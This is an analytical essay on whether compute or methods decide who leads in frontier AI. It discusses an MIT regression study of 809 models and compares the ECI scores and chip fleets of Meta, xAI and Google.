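Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the most detailed attempt to separate the effect of compute from that of methods. Their paper, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. It measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and adjusted the scores for lucky guesses.

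Most of the scores came from a public leaderboard for open-weight models, which the AI platform Hugging Face ran until March 2025. The researchers added proprietary models from other sources and collected the amount of training data for each model by hand. They then used a standard approximation for training compute:

training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Many of the 809 models are adapted from the same base models, with 770 models on the leaderboard tracing back to only 211. The researchers gave each adapted version its base model's count of tokens (words or parts of words), so versions of the same base model that are equal in size have the same compute in the data even if their scores differ.

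The regression equation is

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + company effect + model effect

where y is the adjusted score as a fraction. The left side is the score in log-odds, a scale on which equal steps produce smaller changes in the score as it approaches 0% or 100%. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, and the sample has three periods of about nine to twelve months each. The company effect measures how far a developer's models score above or below what their compute and date would predict. The model effect is whatever remains.

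Mertens and colleagues then divided the variation in scores among these factors using the Shapley method, which adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages each one's contribution.

| Sample | Training compute | Company effects and shared progress | Model effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 32% | 21% | 47% |
| 122 models from ten major developers | 45% | 19% | 36% |

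In the full sample, company effects account for 14% of the variation and shared progress for about 7%. When the researchers split the major developers' models into a larger and a smaller half, company effects accounted for as much as 34%.

These shares depend on which models are in the sample. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th percentile, and compute can explain a lot of variation in performance when it varies that much. In a sample of rivals with nearly equal compute, it could explain almost none, even if every extra operation were just as useful. The 32% and 45% figures therefore can't be used to estimate how much compute matters in the competition between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

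### What extra compute is worth

The coefficient β is easier to apply to other cases. Ten times as much training compute raises the log-odds by β, which is 0.789, so doubling compute raises them by 0.789 × log₁₀(2) = 0.24. A score of 80% has log-odds of ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39. If nothing else changed, a lab at 80% could expect twice the compute to raise its log-odds to 1.62 (adding before rounding), or a score of about 83.5%.

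The gain may be smaller for large models. In a separate regression on the 61 largest models from the major developers, the coefficient is only 0.467, so doubling compute would raise a score of 80% to about 82.2%. The sample is small, but it's closer to the frontier than the full set of 809 models, most of which come from small developers.

The same coefficient, β, converts the other effects into compute. An effect of e changes the score as much as multiplying training compute by 10^(e ÷ β). The period effect for the last nine months is 0.692, so a developer in late 2022 or 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match the score of a typical model from late 2024 or early 2025.

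The effect for the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, is 0.702, so all the measured improvement had happened by then, and the estimate of 7.5 doesn't show steady progress. Among the ten major developers, the shared gain is only about 2.2-fold and is not statistically distinguishable from no gain.

The next table converts the company effects in the same way. All are relative to small developers.

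| Developer | Company effect | Standard error | Equivalent compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 61 |
| 01.AI | 1.07 | 0.16 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3 |

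Nvidia and Microsoft, the two companies with the highest factors, made small models that scored highly for their size, but they didn't make the best models overall. Their use of larger "teacher" models probably helps explain their high factors, because the researchers count it as part of the company effect. Nvidia made its Minitron models by shrinking a larger one, and Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on text written by larger models. The totals for the small models don't include the compute that went into the larger ones.

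The estimates in the table are too imprecise to rank OpenAI and Anthropic. Their effects differ by 0.07, about a tenth of either standard error. With β held fixed, a 95% interval for OpenAI's compute factor runs from one-fifth to about 550, and Anthropic's from one-fifth to about 380. The two estimates probably share some of their error, since both depend on how much the regression attributes to compute in very large models, but a difference this small still means little when it rests on a handful of models. xAI's estimate is higher than either, but just as imprecise.

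Models from the same company also vary a great deal. Across the ten major developers, a model at the 90th percentile of model effects used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after allowing for company and date. Specialisation accounts for some of this, because a developer may tune one model for mathematics and another for conversation. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the spread is 186-fold. The analysis also treats each company's effect as constant over the whole period, so if a developer's methods improved faster than other developers', the gain appears as a difference between its models.

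Company effects can also reflect compute, because the regression accounts only for training compute. If a lab uses 90% of its R&D compute for experiments and other preparation, and this work leads to better methods, the regression attributes the benefit to the company. Two labs' company effects could differ mainly because one had more compute for experiments. Total compute use might therefore predict performance better than training compute does, but nobody has estimates of it for enough developers to repeat the analysis.

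### The 80–90% figure

The study's best-known result is that higher training compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues calculated this figure from the highest-scoring models of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B (30.2%) and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (84.6%). They attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance to compute and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

The percentage attributed to compute depends on the starting point. The published coefficients reproduce both numbers if the calculation starts from a tiny model trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP. The researchers estimate that GPT-4.5 used about four billion times as much compute, so the 88% describes the gap between a frontier model and a very small one. If the calculation starts from 10²⁵ FLOP, which is closer to the scale of a serious competitor, compute explains only about two-thirds of GPT-4.5's performance.

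The change from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 is more informative because it doesn't depend on an arbitrary starting point. The score rose by 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute added 2.9, more than the whole improvement, while shared progress added 0.7, company effects added 0.3 and the model effect subtracted 1.3. (The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.) The researchers conclude that a firm is unlikely to stay ahead at the frontier without better access to compute.

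This is good evidence that frontier models needed far more compute over time, but training compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two models, and rivals at a single date are much closer together. If one lab had 2.8 times another's training compute, the ratio between OpenAI's and xAI's compute use in December 2025, the coefficient would give it an advantage of 0.35 in log-odds, enough to lift a score of 80% to 85%. The model effects of Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 differ by 1.3, almost four times as much. Compute dominates the comparison over time because a 5,000-fold increase outweighs even a difference of that size.

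In the regression on larger models, the difference between the company effects of OpenAI and Meta is equivalent to a 31-fold difference in compute. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that differences in methods could easily determine which of two labs with similar resources ranks higher.

### Estimated compute and missing reasoning models

The compute figures for the most important models are weak. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rarely disclose the size of their models or training data, so the researchers took estimates for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai. They acknowledge that these are very uncertain.

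For GPT-4.5's training compute, the study uses 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP, or about 4 × 10²⁷, which is more than OpenAI's hardware could plausibly have performed. At the top of Epoch AI's ranges, 100,000 H100s running for 165 days could perform only about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, even at full 16-bit speed. The middle of the ranges, at a more realistic 30% of peak speed, gives about 2 × 10²⁶, one-twentieth of the study's figure.

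With that lower number, compute would have grown about 250-fold from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. At the same coefficient, that growth would account for 1.9 of the 2.5 log-odds of improvement, or about three-quarters. Correcting the inputs would also change the coefficient. Random errors in compute tend to make its effect look too small, so the true share could be higher.

The researchers repeated the analysis without the 16 estimates. DeepSeek's V3 then replaced GPT-4.5 as the best model, and compute contributed 1.5 to the improvement since Llama 2. The scores for V3 and Llama 2 imply a total improvement of 1.8, so compute still accounts for most of it. But the study's table gives the total as 2.5, and the components it lists add up to 1.2, so at least one entry must be wrong.

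The compute figure for DeepSeek V3 also looks too high. The study uses about 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Epoch AI estimates 4.0 × 10²⁴ for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but putting all 671 billion into the formula, with V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, gives close to the study's number. An overestimate this large makes a developer look inefficient, which may explain why DeepSeek comes last in the table of company effects.

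Mertens and colleagues also excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because these models use extra compute when they answer questions and the data don't record how much. Adding them barely changes how much of the variation each factor explains, but training compute then explains less of the progress at the frontier. This matters for the current ranking because the leading labs all compete using reasoning models.

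By September 2025, two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI. Training compute for the largest models had grown about fivefold a year, but those models weren't always the best. Over the same period, the top ECI score rose from about 126 to 150, so better methods, including reasoning, must have produced much of the gain. Epoch AI expected the slow growth in the best models' training compute to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing fast and would soon take up a large part of the budget.

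### Grok 4 and GPT-5

xAI's Grok 4, released on 9 July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released four weeks later, show how far training compute and performance can diverge. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of both models and labels both figures speculative.

| Model | Training compute | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 150.0 |

xAI used about 7.6 times as much training compute but got a slightly lower score. By the MIT coefficient, an advantage of that size should be worth 0.69 in log-odds. On a test where GPT-5 scored 80%, an equally efficient Grok 4 would have scored about 89%.

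The three-point difference in ECI is too small to show that GPT-5 was better, since Grok 4's 90% interval runs from 144.7 to 153.7. The stronger evidence is that Grok 4 had no clear lead despite its much larger training run. The two runs could have been equal in size only if the compute estimates were wrong by a combined factor of 7.6. Errors that large are possible because the estimates are speculative, but Epoch AI also considers Grok 4 probably inefficient for its size.

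Part of the difference could come from what counts as training compute. If OpenAI used a larger model to write training material for GPT-5, the larger model's compute contributed to GPT-5's performance but isn't included in its training compute total. Epoch AI raises this possibility for smaller models in general and leaves open whether such compute should count.

Models trained with nearly equal compute also differ in performance. Six open-weight models released between July and December 2025 each took between 4.2 and 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimates. Their ECI scores range from 140.6, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to 146.6, for DeepSeek-V3.2. At its recent pace, the frontier advances six points in about five months. Some of the spread is noise, because several scores have uncertainty intervals more than ten points wide. DeepSeek's model also came out four months after OpenAI's.

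GPT-5 and Grok 4 are evidence against the idea that the largest training run produces the best model, but much weaker evidence against the idea that the lab with the most compute does. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had about 203,000 H100e at the end of 2024. OpenAI had almost twice as much, and its lead widened during 2025. OpenAI very likely had more total compute while the two labs were developing these models, but it used less than xAI on the final training run.

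## Why did Meta and xAI fall short of the lead with large fleets?

Neither Meta nor xAI has held the top score on the ECI. Meta had enough chips in 2025 to build a much better model than Llama 4, so the poor result suggests weak methods more than a shortage of compute. xAI came within a point of the record less than a year after it opened its first large data centre, then fell back while OpenAI and Anthropic added compute faster.

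### From Llama 3.1 to Llama 4

Meta was almost level with the leaders in July 2024. Its largest model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, scores 129.0, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table uses Epoch AI's data from September 2026 to compare Meta's releases with the best score any model had reached by each release date.

| Meta's model | Release | Score | Record at the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
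| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.6 | 11.6 |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 152.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 | 6.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 154.3 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 8.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 155.2 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 7.3 |

Llama 4 Maverick scored four points higher than Llama 3.1, released almost nine months earlier, while the record rose by more than 14 points over the same period. DeepSeek's V3 had already reached Maverick's score in December 2024.

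More than half of the gap came from reasoning. Maverick wasn't a reasoning model, while Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek had all released one by April 2025. Meta also trailed among models without reasoning. The best of these, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 137.6, which was seven points below the record and 4.6 points above Maverick.

Behemoth may have been better than Maverick, but Meta didn't release it, which suggests that the improvement wasn't worth the cost of serving such a large model. Maverick remained Meta's best released model for a year, and the day before Muse Spark came out, it was 25 points below the record.

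### What went wrong with Llama 4

Meta may have fallen short because it used much of its AI compute for other work. According to outside estimates cited by Epoch AI, roughly half of that compute went to choosing posts and advertisements in mid-2025.

The other half was more than enough to train a better model than Maverick. DeepSeek's R1, released eleven weeks earlier, scored 139.7, almost seven points higher. The 32,000 H100s that Meta used for Behemoth could have done R1's training, an estimated 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in about five days at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed. Experiments would have taken additional compute, but DeepSeek had far fewer chips than Meta for its own.

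The division of chips between Meta's recommendation systems and its AI lab could matter more for its later models. If Meta had shut down its recommendation systems in December 2025 and given the lab every working chip, the lab would have had about 1.8 million H100e, roughly as many as OpenAI, instead of 1.0 million. The coefficient in the MIT study of 809 models implies that 1.8 times as much training compute would raise a score of 80% to about 83%. The lab would also have gained compute for experiments, which that coefficient doesn't capture. Still, Meta's advertising business explains why its lab ranked fourth in compute use much better than it explains why Llama 4 failed.

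Technical choices fit the evidence better. Meta says Muse Spark can match Llama 4 Maverick on key abilities with less than a tenth of the compute, according to Particle.news' *Meta Launches Muse Spark, a Proprietary Model From Superintelligence Labs*. Reasoning methods could account for much of this reduction, and several other labs had adopted them before Meta released Llama 4.

Critics also accused Meta of manipulating Llama 4's test results. Fortune (2026) quotes a Meta executive, who has since left, denying in April 2025 that the company had trained on test questions. Even if the accusation were true, it wouldn't explain Meta's low position, because training on the tests would have raised Llama 4's scores and the real gap would have been larger than 11.6 points.

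The evidence on management is indirect. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded to Llama 4 by rebuilding the whole AI organisation, which he probably wouldn't have done if he had thought Meta only needed more chips. Public accounts of discontent inside the company come mostly from after the rebuilding. *The Warring States Period*, an investor's essay from July 2026, describes morale at Meta as the lowest in its history, with employees "drafted" to produce training data. These problems may have started before the rebuilding, but the essay doesn't connect them to Llama 4.

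### The new lab

*The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, a SemiAnalysis article by Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), describes how Meta assembled its new team. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, mainly to hire its head, Alexandr Wang, and some of his best staff. It spent over $1 billion more to buy out Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross's venture fund. By the end of June 2025, Meta had reportedly hired at least 14 researchers from competitors, most from OpenAI. It offered leading researchers hundreds of millions of dollars each, and sometimes more than a billion.

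The upheaval came after Llama 4, so it can't have caused that model's problems, but it helps explain why Meta then released no new model for a year. Some of the new staff have also left. Meta hired three members of OpenAI's computing team in April 2026, and Kan and colleagues report that one had quit by July because of the culture in Meta's infrastructure organisation.

The lab's first model, Muse Spark, cut the gap to the record from 25 points to six. A Meta executive told Axios that the model wasn't a new state of the art (*Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*, 2026), and the company acknowledged a gap in coding. *Life After Llama* found the model ahead on some health and image tests but weak at coding and agentic work.

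Kan and colleagues write that Muse Spark trailed two open-weight Chinese models from the same month, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. Muse Spark scored higher than both on the ECI, with 152.6 against 149.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 151.0 for Kimi K2.6. Its lead over Kimi is well within the margin of error, but its lead over DeepSeek is probably real.

A lack of training data may explain Muse Spark's weakness at coding. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts whole tasks and learns from an automatic check of the result. Each task needs a realistic setting and a reliable check, and labs pay $5,000 or more for one good coding task. Kan and colleagues say that Anthropic has bought coding tasks more aggressively than any other lab, and they consider this an important reason for its strength at coding.

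Meta has tried to catch up by using its own workforce. In late May 2026 it announced a new organisation in which about 3,000 engineers would write such tasks full-time. By comparison, experts on Mercor, a large supplier of training data, worked about 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to around 4,800 full-time workers. Meta has also started to record its employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements to make the tasks resemble real office work.

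The results so far are mixed. In November 2026, Meta's small model Muse Ember scored 40.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a computer terminal, while Anthropic's similarly priced Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 32.8%. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's code, Claude Haiku 5.5 led Muse Ember by 34.9% to 27.2%. A lack of data is therefore a plausible cause of Muse Spark's weakness, but the extra tasks haven't clearly fixed that weakness.

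### Judging Meta by its rate of improvement

Kan and colleagues argue that Meta's lab should be judged by its rate of improvement rather than its starting point. They say a company that replaces its whole team should expect a temporary setback, and they believe Meta has now recovered from its own. In their view, a frontier lab needs data, talent and compute, and Meta is the only hyperscaler on track to be world-class at all three. Even in their optimistic case, though, Meta would not catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic before the end of 2026.

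Meta's rate of improvement depends on which models one compares. It gained 19.5 points in the year between Maverick and Muse Spark, while the record rose by 13.9. If both rates continued, Meta would close the remaining gap of 7.3 points in about 16 months. But Meta gained only 2.6 points in the four months between Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.2, or about eight points a year. At that pace it would never catch up, because the record has been rising by 14 points a year. The lower rate is a rough estimate, since the two models' uncertainty intervals overlap.

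Meta's first jump was probably easier than the next one would be. A lab far behind can adopt methods its competitors have already tested, such as reasoning, while a lab near the frontier has to find more of its improvements itself. Meta's rapid recovery is therefore good evidence that its new team is competent, but weaker evidence that the company will overtake the leaders.

Meta's later models performed well on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index until the index changed. On 2 September 2026, Muse Spark 1.3 ranked third, behind two Claude models (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026). On 12 October, Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Muse Wonder Full scored 56, two points below Claude Opus 5.5 and three points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Chen, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on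 AI*, 2026).

Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new edition in which most of the tests use private questions or answers. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and GPT-6 Astra followed with 57. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Muse Wonder Full can't have scored more than 50, so its gap to the leader had grown from two points to at least eight, although the model hadn't changed.

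Meta may have tuned its models to well-known public tests, which would raise their scores on the old edition of the index more than on the new one. But the new edition also tests different skills. Science now makes up a quarter of the score, while Meta designed Muse Wonder for personal and professional tasks. Muse Wonder Full had the best result on GDP.pdf, a test of office work, but that test counts for only 5% of the index.

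In November, Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) listed a score of 44 for the standard Muse Wonder. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the same index. Muse Wonder was also expensive for its score, at $6.95 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 and cost $1.27.

Meta did better with cheap models. Muse Ember scored 36, the same as Claude Haiku 5.5, and cost $0.14 per task, about a third as much. Zuckerberg had said in July that Meta was focusing on strong models "at very low cost", so a ranking of the most capable models measures only part of what the lab was trying to do. But a low price doesn't prove that a model is efficient to run, because Meta can afford to sell at a loss.

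Muse Wonder is also the first evidence of what Prometheus, Meta's largest new data centre, can contribute. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports that the company trained both versions at the gigawatt-scale Ohio site and built them on larger base models than Muse Spark's. Meta compared Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks targeted in training and on unfamiliar ones. Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than its score on the targeted ones would predict, based on how Muse Spark 1.3 scored on both. If this holds outside Meta's own tests, more compute gave Meta a model that generalises better, though it still could not match the leaders.

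### xAI's rapid rise and later decline

xAI started with much less than Meta. The first chips in Colossus 1, its data centre in Memphis, began operating around September 2024. By the end of that year, the company had about as much compute as Anthropic. Its models then improved quickly, as the same Epoch AI data show.

| xAI's model | Release | Score | Record at the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
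| Grok 2 (updated version) | December 2024 | 130.8 | o1-mini, 136.6 | 5.9 |
| Grok 3 | April 2025 | 139.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.6 | 5.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | o3-pro, 147.5 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 152.1 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.2 | 4.1 |
| Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 | 9.4 |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 153.9 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 8.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 156.2 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 6.3 |

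Grok 4 came out about ten months after Colossus 1 began operating. The 90% interval for its score runs from 145.3 to 148.5, so it may have been the best model for four weeks, until OpenAI released GPT-5. In the 13 months from Grok 4 to Grok 4.6, xAI gained nine points while the record rose by 15.

Changes in compute explain some of this decline. xAI's compute roughly tripled in 2025, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's grew faster, which left xAI with the least compute of the five leading American labs.

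xAI may also have reached the top in a way that was hard to repeat. At 30% of peak speed, Grok 4's estimated training compute would have occupied the company's entire fleet of December 2024 for about 96 days. The same calculation for OpenAI and GPT-5 gives about a week. Both fleets grew during 2025, and the estimates of training compute are speculative, but the contrast is very large. It suggests that xAI put much more of its compute into one training run, while OpenAI had more left for experiments and customers. A huge training run can improve one model quickly. Experiments are more likely to produce methods that also improve the next one.

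Rankings differ on how far xAI has recovered. iClarified's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6, Matching GPT-5.6 Sol on AI Index* (2026) put Grok 4.6 level with one of OpenAI's strongest models, but Grok scored almost five points lower on the ECI, where the two models' intervals don't overlap.

### Why xAI rented out its chips

In May 2026, xAI's parent, SpaceX, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Google also agreed to rent chips. *The Warring States Period* gives the price as $1.25 billion a month for Anthropic and $920 million a month for Google, or about $26 billion a year in total.

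Google's share is 110,000 chips, which a commenter on the essay identifies as part of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. If they are GB200s, they equal about 275,000 H100e, and together with Colossus 1 they nearly match all the compute xAI used in December 2025. SpaceX planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100e, so xAI may still have substantial compute left.

The essay argues that xAI had spare capacity because its older Grok models were no longer competitive. If so, xAI had more chips than it had good uses for. But SpaceX also had a strong financial reason to rent the chips out. The commenter estimates that Google is paying about $48 billion a year per gigawatt, four times the usual price under a long contract. At that price, a company might rent out chips that its own researchers could have used well, and spend the income on more chips later.

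The rentals can't have caused xAI's decline, because the decline came first. In early May, xAI's best model was almost ten points below the record. After xAI agreed to give up Colossus 1, the gap narrowed to 6.3 points by mid-August.

Better data may account for some of that recovery. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reports that xAI trained Grok 4.5 with Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool. *The Warring States Period* adds that SpaceX acquired Cursor and used its data for training. Colossus 2 was growing at the same time, so extra compute may also have contributed. xAI hasn't published enough about Grok 4.5 to show how much each factor mattered.

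### How quickly compute buys entry

A company with enough money and chips can get close to the frontier in less than a year. xAI did it about ten months after Colossus 1 opened. Meta's new lab took about nine months to release Muse Spark. Its score would have been a record less than five months earlier.

Neither case isolates the effect of compute, because both companies also paid for staff and data. A very large fleet may not be necessary, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than either company's best model in Epoch AI's September data.

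The clearest advantage of a rich parent company is that it can pay for repeated attempts at the frontier. *The Warring States Period* points out that Meta, SpaceX and Google have other businesses that can fund them. Meta could abandon Behemoth, replace its researchers and go a year without a new model, and still return with more compute than before. A start-up that depended on selling its latest model might not have survived a setback like Llama 4.

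Taking the lead is harder than catching up, because the leaders keep improving in the meantime. xAI was less than a point behind in July 2025, then fell further back even as its compute tripled. It needed to expand faster than OpenAI and Anthropic or find better methods to overtake them, and it didn't do either in 2025.

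## Has owning the most chips put Google in the lead?

Google owns more AI chips than any other firm, but its models have rarely been the best. From GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023 to 1 September 2026, Google held the ECI record for 39 days, or about 3% of the time. More than half of its working chips probably served cloud customers and other Google products. But its lab, Google DeepMind, probably still had about as much compute for research as OpenAI. The way Google divides its chips therefore better explains why it didn't dominate than why it fell behind.

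### From PaLM 2 to the Flash models

The table compares Google's main releases with the best rival model at the time, using Epoch AI's data from September 2026.

| Google's model | Release | Score | Best rival at the time | Google's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | May 2023 | 114.7 | GPT-4, 126.2 | −11.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | December 2023 | 116.9 | GPT-4, 126.2 | −9.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 127.2 | GPT-4o, 128.8 | −1.6 |
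| Gemini 2.0 Pro | February 2025 | 135.6 | o1, 142.7 | −7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | o1, 142.7 | +2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 154.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.2 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 154.4 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | −7.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 157.1 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | −5.4 |

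Google's models were well behind GPT-4 in 2023, despite a forecast that year that Google's compute would put it far ahead of OpenAI. PaLM 2's score is very uncertain, but the whole 90% interval for Gemini 1.0 Pro lies below GPT-4's. Epoch AI's data don't include the larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so the real gap may have been smaller. In these data, no Google model passed the original GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release.

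By then Google was less than two points behind the record. It fell back when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, then took the record from OpenAI's o1 on 31 March 2025 with its own reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI regained the record with o3 on 16 April. Gemini 3 Pro led from 18 November to 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro. Of the thirteen models that set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI made ten, Google two and Anthropic one.

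After Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google released no proprietary model above its smaller Flash line for seven months. Its best score rose by 2.5 points between February and August 2026, while the record rose by 6.3. Google's chip holdings had grown from 1.4 million H100e to 5.0 million during 2025, so the company lost ground while many of those chips were coming into use.

### Gemini 4

On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among AI developers, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. Google then released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the first, Argon, a score of 53 on 30 September, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

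Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis changed its index and Argon fell behind GPT-6 Astra, but Gemini 4 Carbon took first place the next day. Google had gone from seventh to first in less than eight weeks, too short a time for its compute to have changed much. Google's lead was brief again, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 twelve days later.

Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Google's newest model third in mid-November. Neon scored 61, one point more than Carbon. Fable 5.2 led with 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second.

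Some people thought less of Gemini 4 than its scores would suggest. The day after Argon's launch, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) reported complaints about Gemini 4's real-world use, which Google rejected. The Arena rankings partly support the complaints. In November, Argon came second for text answers but eleventh for work as an agent, according to *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026). Neon came second as an agent, behind Fable 5.2.

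### Where Google's chips go

About 3.4 million of Google's 5 million H100e were in operation in December 2025. If DeepMind had used all of them, it would have had twice as much compute as OpenAI. But about half served Google Cloud, and Google expected that share to be slightly higher in 2026.

Google Cloud rents chips to other companies, including Anthropic, and runs models from other developers. It also serves Gemini to businesses, which Epoch AI counts towards DeepMind's compute use. The other half of the fleet supports DeepMind's research, Gemini's consumer products, and older services such as search and advertising. Epoch AI calculates DeepMind's share by estimating its part of each half:

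(50% for Cloud × 35%) + (50% for internal use × 57%) = 46%

Multiplying these medians by the working fleet gives a rough division of the chips:

| Half of the fleet | DeepMind's research and Gemini | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 0.6 million H100e | 1.1 million H100e |
| Internal use | 1.0 million H100e | 0.7 million H100e |

The 35% estimate comes from comparing Google with its rivals. Anthropic probably used less than 1 million H100e to serve all its customers, and Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, ranked Google behind Anthropic and OpenAI in sales of AI to businesses. Epoch AI therefore doubts that Gemini's business customers needed as much as 1 million H100e. It gives a range of 20% to 61%.

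Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind uses 40% to 81% of the internal half. In 2025, Google's parent, Alphabet, reported spending $16.8 billion on a category that consists mostly of shared AI research, an amount equal to almost 90% of OpenAI's R&D spending. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40% of all Google's compute. But Google has many other uses for its chips. Its advertising business is about as large as Meta's, which probably uses around half of Meta's AI compute, and its maps, translation and self-driving cars need AI chips too.

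The resulting interval for DeepMind is so wide that the lab could have had less compute than Anthropic or considerably more than OpenAI.

DeepMind looks stronger if we count only research and training. SemiAnalysis's 40% would come to about 1.4 million H100e, compared with roughly 0.9 million for OpenAI. Alphabet's accounts suggest a figure closer to 1 million, though Epoch AI calls this evidence weak. Neither estimate suggests that DeepMind had less research compute than its rivals, so a shortage probably doesn't explain its position in mid-2026.

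Still, Google may have given up an advantage by using some of its Cloud chips to serve outside customers. If DeepMind had also received those chips, it would have had about 2.7 million H100e, or 1.7 times its estimated compute. But as with Meta's lab, the coefficient in the MIT study implies that this much extra training compute would raise test scores only modestly, and Google would have lost the revenue from those customers.

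### The benefits of TPUs

Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes about three quarters of Google's compute to TPUs. Their clearest benefit is lower cost. SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than an Nvidia GB200 of similar peak speed. Google also avoids paying a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI infers that DeepMind pays under $1 per H100e-hour, less than half the price of renting Nvidia chips.

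DeepMind can therefore do more research with the same budget, but Google shares some of this advantage with its competitors. Anthropic rents TPUs from Google and, according to Epoch AI, agreed to a multi-gigawatt expansion in April 2026. Google earns money from the arrangement, but it is supplying a lab whose models often outperform Google's.

### Reorganisation, caution and coding agents

Google had two major AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, until it merged them in April 2023. Combining them may have delayed Gemini, but it can't explain Google's weakness in 2026. Google was within two points of the ECI record about a year after the merger and took the record twice in 2025.

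Caution about releases also explains little of the gap. Google restricted access to Gemini 4 at first. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, reports that the company offered Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners, and Carbon also went to selected users. But Artificial Analysis tested both models before their public release, so the restrictions didn't keep them out of its ranking.

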